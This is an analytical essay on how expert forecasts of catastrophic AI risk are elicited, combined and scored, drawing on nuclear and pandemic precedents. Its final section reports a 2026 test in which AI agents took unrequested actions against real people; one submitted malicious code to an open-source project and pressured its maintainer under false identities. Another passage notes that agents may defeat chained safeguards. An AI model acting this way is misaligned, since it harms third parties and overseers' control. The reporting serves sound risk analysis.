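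The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but that is no reason to trust them more, since all five were the same model with different instructions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, then by the formula used earlier, five personas provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. They were also sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

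In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that attackers would do less damage with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools can slow skilled attackers down, but part of the effect came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the average ransom without AI has a 90% chance of being USD 1 million and a 10% chance of being 41 million, so its expected value is 5 million. If a simulated expert then estimates that it is 2 million with AI, within a narrow range, the most likely value doubles. But the expected value falls by more than half, because the estimate leaves out the unlikely extreme, which is what matters for catastrophic risk.

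### Can these models judge guidance?

These risk models are better suited to testing a safeguard than the two scenarios in the Delphi study, because the user has to state what the safeguard does. If a rule would halve the attackers' success at one essential stage and nothing else changes, the model halves the expected damage. Someone who disagrees can point to the exact number they think is wrong. The modellers also have to explain failed predictions, such as a tenfold increase in damage that doesn't appear in crime statistics. Murray and colleagues hope to go further by publishing predictions for uplift studies of cyberattacks before anyone runs them.

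They also propose a way of setting thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate USD 1 billion of yearly damage from AI-assisted cybercrime, and the ransomware scenario represents a tenth of that problem. Developers would then need enough safeguards to keep yearly damage from that scenario below USD 100 million. But the one-tenth share is another judgement, and the nine scenarios do not add up to a total for all cybercrime.

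The method is also weakest for the largest harms. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so Murray and colleagues expect to underestimate total harm where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they advise modelling those events separately. They also leave some links between factors out of the model. If attacks succeed more often, more gangs will probably try them, and a model that treats the two as unrelated does not include this effect. They hope to extend the method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and ransomware against small firms does far less harm than an event that kills a million people.

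For now, Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They published this first attempt so that other experts could dispute the numbers.

### How the combining rule can decide the answer

Whichever method organisers use to collect estimates, someone has to combine them into one. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* notes that a group can do this through discussion or with a formula. A formula is more transparent, but the several in use can give very different results.

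Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, and the company's guidance forbids release if the chance is above 5%.

The mean is 36.6 / 5, or 7.3%, so the company must not release the model. The median, or middle estimate, is 1%, which would allow release. The geometric mean of the odds would also allow it, at 1.6%. This method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

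Changing one expert's answer shows what each rule is sensitive to:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 7.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Highest is 10% instead of 30% | 3.3% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Lowest is 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 7.3% | 1% | 0.6% |

If the company uses the mean, the most worried expert's estimate alone determines whether it can release the model. That is a serious weakness if the expert has misread the question. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 30% adds six percentage points to the overall risk. The median is hard for any one person to manipulate, but it would stay at 1% even if the highest estimate were 90%. The geometric mean of odds suits small probabilities because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the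 step from 1% to 10%. However, an overconfident optimist can pull the result down, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

Saeri and colleagues reported the mean of the experts' estimates. The experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and a few high estimates can raise a mean, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities may be well above what a typical panel member believed. The data are public, so anyone can calculate how many of the 18 risks would stay above 10% using medians instead.

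The IDEA guide also uses means, averaging the lowest, highest and best estimates separately. It recommends this method for its simplicity, but acknowledges that in two large studies the method did worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions.

When a model multiplies several factors, the result also depends on whether the experts' estimates are averaged before or after multiplying. Suppose an attack has two stages, and one expert gives each stage a 10% chance of success while another gives each 90%. Multiplying first gives 1% for one expert and 81% for the other, with a mean of 41%. Averaging first gives 50% for each stage and 25% for the attack. Murray and colleagues do the equivalent of multiplying first. Their simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that person, so it never mixes different experts' estimates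 of the same attack.

Anyone who chooses the rule for combining estimates after seeing them can pick the one whose result they prefer. Guidance that sets a numerical threshold should therefore state in advance how to combine the estimates that a company will compare with the threshold. Organisers should also publish the individual estimates, as Hemming and colleagues recommend. In the example, the individual estimates would show the company's leaders that one expert thinks the risk is 300 times higher than another does. The leaders could not learn this from a combined estimate of 7.3%, 1% or 1.6%.

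## How accurate are expert judgements about rare events?

When two experts' estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 300, a company needs some way to decide whom to believe. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes works for weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, but people who forecast catastrophes rarely get such feedback.

### Calibration and scores

Experts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

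Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. The most common is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), then adds up the squares. If a forecaster gives rain 80% and it rains, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it stays dry, the score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

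AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that mid-ranked forecasters in a large tournament on world events had an average Brier score of roughly 0.32. Someone who makes every prediction with 80% confidence, and is right 80% of the time, would get the same score. At 93%, the average would be about 0.13, close to that of the best "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in such tournaments.

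The Brier score is much less helpful for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 1% will average 0.0198 (lower is better), one who says 3% will average 0.0206, and one who calls the event impossible will average 0.0200. The third forecaster is badly wrong but scores almost as well as the first. The logarithmic score, another common rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens. But until it happens, that person has the best score under either rule.

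### Telling 1% from 3%

Suppose an expert gives many different events a 1% chance each, and an analyst wants to know whether such events really happen 1% of the time or 3% of the time. The difference matters to a company that won't accept a risk above 2%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the error, the number of questions the analyst needs is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.01)²

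This comes to about 240 questions. The analyst should then see two or three events if the expert is right and about seven if the true rate is 3%. The formula gives a slightly low number of questions when the counts are this small, and it assumes the analyst is checking only whether the expert's estimate is too low. Checking for errors in both directions takes about 290 questions. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 2,400.

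The questions must also be independent. Asking whether each of 240 companies will have a model stolen next year doesn't provide 240 separate tests if they all use the same vulnerable software. The answers must also be known, which rules out forecasts for 2050. The same shortage of events makes a company's record without incidents weak evidence, although an expert can at least answer questions about many subjects.

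### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts without waiting for the events of interest. In his classical model, the analyst adds test questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

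With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the truth below the low value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. The analyst measures how far the expert's actual results depart from this pattern with the statistic

2 × N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. An expert with five in each interval, whose ranges missed the truth half the time, scores about 0.0001.

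A second score measures information, and is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can exclude anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off. Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less, so an expert can't get a high weight by giving ranges that are narrow but wrong.

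Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested whether these weights beat a simple average in 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, then compared the two methods on the remaining questions. On a measure that combines accuracy and information, the weights did better in 26 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of the weights doing better in at least that many studies would be about one in 1,000.

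This is good evidence for testing experts, but the weighted combinations' advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, they were about twice as informative as the simple averages but only about 75% as accurate. They may be a poor choice for a company worried about the worst case, because a narrower range is more likely to leave it out.

### What could one ask about an AI catastrophe?

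Good test questions would resemble the steps that lead to a catastrophe. An analyst might obtain unpublished results on how often hired attackers got past a model's safeguards, or how many DNA-synthesis firms shipped a suspicious test order, and ask experts to estimate them. Experts who can't do this accurately should probably not get much weight when they estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack.

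A recent exercise comes close to this. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

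| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, whom a company might ask first, did worst, but Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them not statistically significant. The trial was also small. Its success rates imply that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the true success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. A forecast of 27% was clearly too high, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the models.

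The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or costs USD 1 trillion. The median estimate was 0.3%. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results best, it was 0.18%, so using only their forecasts would have changed the estimate very little. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

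They might have been too stubborn, or they might have reasoned that the trial covered only one step. An outbreak also depends on who wants to cause one, whether they can obtain materials, and how quickly health authorities respond. A useful set of test questions would need to cover those steps too. Even then, doing well on ordinary quantities wouldn't prove that someone can distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

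### The record on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute organised the largest test so far of forecasts about catastrophe, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. They discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade each other.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score these answers, so they rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. This encourages people to take other views seriously,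 but participants can predict each other's forecasts perfectly even if those forecasts are wrong.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered AI's scores on three standard tests and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

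Specialists did better on those four questions, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule is no use for forecasting a catastrophe, since it will appear very accurate until one occurs.

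The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. Forecasters with equally good records disagree about the risk, so their records don't show whose view to adopt.

For a later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk for 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

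Because of that error, a company that used the experts' baseline figure to set its safeguards would have planned for a 0.3% risk, when the experts' own answers implied 1.5% under conditions that already existed. The conditional estimates were more useful than the predicted timing, because the company could switch from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as a model passed the test.

Unlike the Delphi study of 272 experts, the biosecurity study also named the safeguards. When its experts imagined that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against tricks that bypass safeguards, and the law required DNA-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders. In the experts' opinion, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. This estimate is still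 opinion, but because it concerns specific measures, later evidence about each one could show that it was wrong.

Forecasts over a single year have been somewhat more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five technical tests and fairly close on two others. But the forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of USD 16 billion, and the actual figure was USD 30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. That rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own models rather than a measure of harm, so the change doesn't establish how dangerous they are.

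The forecasters erred in both directions. They expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, then overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices in a laboratory. Simply doubling or halving an expert's estimate of catastrophic risk would therefore not reliably correct it.

### What the continuing panel shows in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of over 330 AI experts and 60 superforecasters every month to see how forecasts change as AI improves. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May. For one question, participants forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median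 superforecaster 3.5.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the improvement the panel expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. This is only one result, but the panel underestimated progress, as forecasters did in 2022, even though its members had since seen how fast AI was improving.

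Between mid-2025 and this round, the panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by more. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Those dates depend heavily on the question. Panellists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a top-10% professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. So the 2050 date is partly a forecast of the panel's own opinions. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had already revised its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it presented another question of this kind.

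Forecasts can depend heavily on a question's exact terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. But the question counts a solution only after the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, which takes at least two years from formal publication. Two forecasters could therefore both give 5%, one because they doubted AI's ability and the other because they expected the institute to be slow, and readers couldn't tell from the number that their views of AI were very different.

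### Why do estimates of catastrophe differ so much?

The 272 experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that tournament forecasts for the same year are only 0.01–0.35%. The experts' estimate is about 60 to 2,000 times as high, but the two kinds of estimate also differ in ways other than the forecasters' opinions.

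| | Study of 272 experts | 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Size of catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over USD 100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | About 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity |
| Cause | One of 24 AI risks | AI as a whole |
| When people answered | Late 2025 | 2022 |
| How they answered | Shared 100 points among five levels of harm | Gave a probability for each event |
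| Summary figure | Mean | Median |

The difference in death toll alone could account for much of the gap. If events become four times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, going from one million to 800 million deaths would cut a probability of 21.5% to about 0.4%, close to the top of the tournament range. To reach 0.01%, events would have to become 14 times rarer with each tenfold rise. Nobody knows the right factor for AI. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may think that a system able to kill a million people could probably kill 800 million. The difference in definition would then explain very little of the gap.

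The financial threshold widens the gap further. Hurricane Katrina did more than USD 100 billion of damage in 2005, so an expert could expect a "catastrophe" of that size from cyberattacks and still think mass death very unlikely. Using a mean instead of a median probably also raises the higher figure.

The answer format may also have pushed up the probabilities of extreme outcomes. People who divide 100 points among five levels tend to put something on each, and an expert with no idea might give 20 to every level, which is close to the 21.5% that the panel gave the worst level. This doesn't prove that the experts were guessing, and they did distinguish between risks, but the format could also help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with mitigations.

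Two of the differences in the table, however, should have made the tournament's estimates higher. The tournament covered every way that AI could cause a catastrophe, and its forecasts covered about eight years instead of five.

Some of the disagreement is about AI itself. Everyone in the tournament used the same definition and deadline, but the median specialist's estimate for 2030 was about 35 times the median superforecaster's. The best way to find out how much of the remaining gap reflects real disagreement would be to ask the same people both questions.

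Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". Their evidence is a single Metaculus question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or USD 200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs and its financial threshold is twice as high, so agreement between the two would not show that either is right. An order of magnitude is also a wide margin. An estimate of 21.5% would agree with one of 2.2% by this standard, but only the first would exceed the study's 10% reference line.

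### Who answers, and what they have in common

The choice of experts can affect an estimate as much as the question does. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists may be more concerned because they know more, or they may have entered the field because they were already concerned.

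Superforecasters aren't a neutral standard either. They earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics that resolved within months, and in 2022 they underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. Karger and colleagues stress "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve in anticipating rare or unprecedented events".

Small changes in a question's wording can also greatly change the estimates of people who have never thought about the risk. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of unlikely events. Experts are probably harder to sway, but wording may still affect their answers.

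Errors that experts share are the hardest to detect. Averaging forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low, but in 2022 both groups of participants guessed too low on all four AI questions. Participants read the same background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them 5%. If many people start from the same number, their agreement near it adds little evidence that it is right.

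### Are bad numbers better than none?

Some critics conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate the risk, and no accepted theory from which to derive it. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can measure how accurate it is for events this rare. The arithmetic above supports that last point. A precise-looking figure may also make officials more confident than the evidence justifies, and whoever picks the experts can influence the result.

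The opposing view is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Suppose a company expects USD 1 billion in profit from releasing a model, and a catastrophe would do society USD 1 trillion of harm. If the profit is counted as the whole benefit, the release makes sense for society only if the risk is below about 0.1%. Leaders who approve it have in effect judged the risk to be lower than that, even if they never state a figure. Murray and colleagues argue that predictions using words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong, so people learn less from them. For example, the institute could show that experts' forecasts about the virology test were wrong by years only because the experts had given dates.

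Critics are right that an estimate of 0.8% can't show that a company is below a 1% threshold, but their objection applies equally to a committee that calls the same risk "acceptable" and gives no figure. Writing estimates down lets people find some of the errors, especially in the intermediate steps, even if the final probability can never be checked.

If the critics are right, guidance should rely on things evaluators can observe, such as whether a model reaches a set score on a dangerous-capability test, and require specific safeguards when it does. This avoids false precision but still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which score is dangerous, and that decision depends on an unstated view of how probable harm is.

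If the defenders of numbers are right, guidance can keep its numerical thresholds but must set much more detailed rules for the estimates that companies compare with them. It should fix in advance the size of the catastrophe, the period, the wording of the questions, the type of expert and the rule for combining answers. It should also require experts to forecast some results that will be known within a year, so that companies can learn which experts to trust on at least part of the problem.

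Numerical guidance also needs a rule for estimates that are too uncertain to settle a decision. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can test many of the parts that this calculation depends on. AI companies have much less evidence, so their guidance could treat any estimate within a factor of ten of the limit as undecided. With a limit of 1%, a company could proceed if the estimate was below 0.1% and would have to stop if it was above 10%. In between, it would have to add safeguards or gather more evidence before release. The factor of ten is also a judgement, and the gap between the 272 experts and the tournament suggests that it may be too small.

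## What do near misses and disasters reveal about guidance?

Most estimates of catastrophic risk are never tested against real events. Nuclear power and pandemics are exceptions because in each field a disaster occurred soon after experts published a detailed assessment of the danger.

### The reactor safety study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Earlier attempts had gone badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes one estimate from the 1960s of up to one major accident in 500 years of operation, and another that ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 million billion. Rasmussen's team used quantitative risk analysis based on the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.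 Their study, published in 1975, gave a median estimate for a core melt of one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, appointed a panel to review the study. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the error ranges around them (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study had too little data, used some incorrect statistical methods, and dealt poorly with common causes of failure, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. It was also so hard to follow that outside experts could not review it properly. The panel still recommended using the method more widely where the data were good enough.

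Rasmussen replied that the estimate might be about 10 times too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study's figures, argued that the true risk was probably lower than the study's estimate, but if higher, at most four times higher.

On 28 March 1979, six months after the panel reported, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then, light-water reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years. The probability of at least one core melt in that time depends on whose figure one uses:

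| Core-melt rate per reactor-year | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a melt within 700 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | The study's median | 3.4% |
| 1 in 5,000 | Four times the median, the highest rate its defenders thought possible | 13% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Rasmussen's upper limit | 30% |

The accident was therefore almost nine times as likely under Rasmussen's upper limit as under the median. This supports the panel's complaint about error ranges, because the accident would have greatly surprised anyone who had read only the median. But a single accident can't establish the true rate. *Science and Its Limits* adds that the damaged reactor differed from those the study had analysed, and that this could explain most of the discrepancy. That may be true, but the explanation came after the accident, and a regulator relying on the figure beforehand would not have known to make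 an exception for this reactor.

The study did much better at identifying the kind of accident to expect. It concluded that small leaks of coolant, minor operating disturbances and human error all contributed substantially to the risk. All three occurred at Three Mile Island. After a minor disturbance, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect these findings.

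The operators were partly following their training, which had stressed the danger of overfilling the cooling system. They therefore reduced the flow when an instrument seemed to show that the system was nearly full, and following that training more closely would not have helped.

There had also been a near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there, too, cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send plants clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

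Later judgements of the study differ. Wellock credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident, and says this helped restore the study's reputation. Oberkampf (2011), in *Weaknesses and Failures of Risk Assessment*, counts Three Mile Island among the failures of risk analysis because analysts did not recognise what operators might do and grossly underestimated the probability of severe core damage. Both may be right, since the study ranked the dangers well but may have underestimated the total risk. The ranking was more useful, because the regulator could have improved training for small leaks without knowing whether a core melt would happen once in 2,000 years or once in 20,000.

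### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Experts helped decide what to measure, and researchers then answered 140 questions about each country from public sources. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. SaferAI used a similar method to score AI companies' safety frameworks.

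COVID-19 began spreading within months, and both countries soon had some of the highest recorded death rates among rich nations. Haider and colleagues (2020, *Epidemiology & Infection*) found no correlation between countries' scores and either how quickly they detected the disease or their mortality. Abbey and colleagues (2020, *PLoS ONE*) compared OECD members and concluded that the index did not predict how well they responded.

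Defenders of the index reply that recorded deaths are a misleading measure. If two countries each lose 200 people per 100,000, but one records 90% of these deaths and the other 20%, their official rates will be 180 and 40. The country with better testing, which probably also has the higher score, will look more than four times worse. Age also makes high-scoring countries look worse, because they tend to have older populations and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people.

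Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, adjusted for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and compared each country's mortality with what its age structure would predict. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. But this association disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had helped produce the index.

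A large study in *The Lancet* (2022) by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators also adjusted for age and undetected infections, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better.

The index may therefore have had some predictive validity, but researchers can't agree on this even with data from almost every country. They would have far less data on the twelve AI companies that SaferAI scored. A country's leaders can also fail to use its excellent laboratories and emergency plans. Poor results in that case don't show that building laboratories was bad advice.

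### How precursor analysis works

Researchers don't have to wait for disasters, because near misses are more common. Precursor analysis uses near misses to estimate how often a disaster should happen. For each near miss, analysts estimate the probability that it would have become a disaster, given which safeguards had already failed and how reliable the others were. They add these probabilities and divide by the total operating time:

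rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T

Suppose a group of similar systems has run for 200 system-years without a disaster but has had three near misses, with probabilities of 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/50 of becoming disasters. These probabilities add up to 0.031. Dividing by 200 gives an estimated rate of 0.000155, or about 1.6 disasters per 10,000 system-years. The absence of disasters alone would show only that the rate was probably below 1.5% per system-year, a limit almost 100 times higher than the estimate.

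The extra precision comes from the analysts' judgements, and one of them can dominate. The near miss with a probability of 1/50 contributes about 65% of the sum. If the analysts had judged it to be 1/5, the estimated rate would be about seven times higher. Luck matters too, since another 200 system-years might have brought more near misses or fewer. The standard error from this source is approximately

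√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²) / T

This comes to 1.1 in 10,000, not much less than the estimate itself, even if all three probabilities are exactly right.

Counting near misses would also make it much faster to compare companies that follow guidance with those that don't. By the earlier calculation, showing that guidance halves a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would take about 9,400 company-years. If each company had about one serious near miss a year without the guidance, showing that the guidance halves that number would take about 94 company-years, or about eight years with twelve companies. However, the guidance might halve the number of near misses by preventing the mild ones, without halving the risk of catastrophe.

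The American nuclear regulator began a programme of precursor analysis in 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied the method to American reactors' first decade of large-scale operation, from 1969 to 1979, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. This was at least 34 times Rasmussen's median for a core melt. But the world's light-water reactors then ran for 1,500 reactor-years without a melt, which had less than an 8% chance even at the lower rate. The estimate may have been too high, or reactors may have become safer after Three Mile Island, and we can't tell which from the record of melts alone.

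### Assumptions that AI strains

Precursor analysis assumes that people notice and record near misses. A reactor shutdown is hard to overlook, but an AI agent can do something dangerous during one of millions of test runs without anyone reading the log. If companies with better monitoring find more near misses, they will look more dangerous than careless companies, much as countries with better testing looked harder hit during the pandemic.

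Analysts also need to know how reliable the remaining safeguards were. Engineers can test an emergency pump hundreds of times, but the last safeguard in an AI incident may be a volunteer who happens to notice something suspicious. Nobody has measured how often volunteers notice such problems.

A more basic difference is that an AI agent may try to get round a safeguard that blocks it, which a broken valve can't do. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 1,000 times. But if an agent capable of defeating the first has an even chance of defeating each of the others, all three will fail once in 40 times. Analysts who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of all three failing by a factor of 25.

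The calculation also requires systems to stay similar for long enough that their operating time can be added together. AI models change within months, and a company may fix the cause of a near miss straight away, so the calculation measures a risk that has partly gone and omits any that a new model introduces. Slow catastrophes, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions, may not have recognisable near misses.

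These problems make it hard to calculate a credible yearly risk from AI incidents, but the incidents can still show whether guidance named the right danger, whether people followed it, and what they changed afterwards. Disasters in other industries have involved both bad guidance and neglected warnings. Oberkampf lists the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where managers overruled operating data about leaking seals, and the Fukushima accident of 2011, where analysts had grossly underestimated the probability of a large tsunami. Neither clearer instructions to Challenger's managers nor stricter compliance at Fukushima would have corrected these errors.

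### The British test of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do before their public release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test from 25 to 28 July in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do.

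In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

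AISI already had guidelines on sandboxing, which means running an AI system in a closed environment. They recommend fitting the environment to the design of each test. The guidelines dealt with the danger of agents breaking out of their sandbox, but these agents did not try to. They did their damage through internet access that AISI had given them on purpose. The general recommendation covers that access in principle, but it sets no limit on how capable a model with that access can be.

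Whether AISI followed its guidelines depends on how one reads them. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. This could count as a failure to follow the guidelines, since a test of a far more capable model needs a different environment. But the guidelines were also at least partly at fault, because requiring a new decision for each new model could have prevented the mistake.

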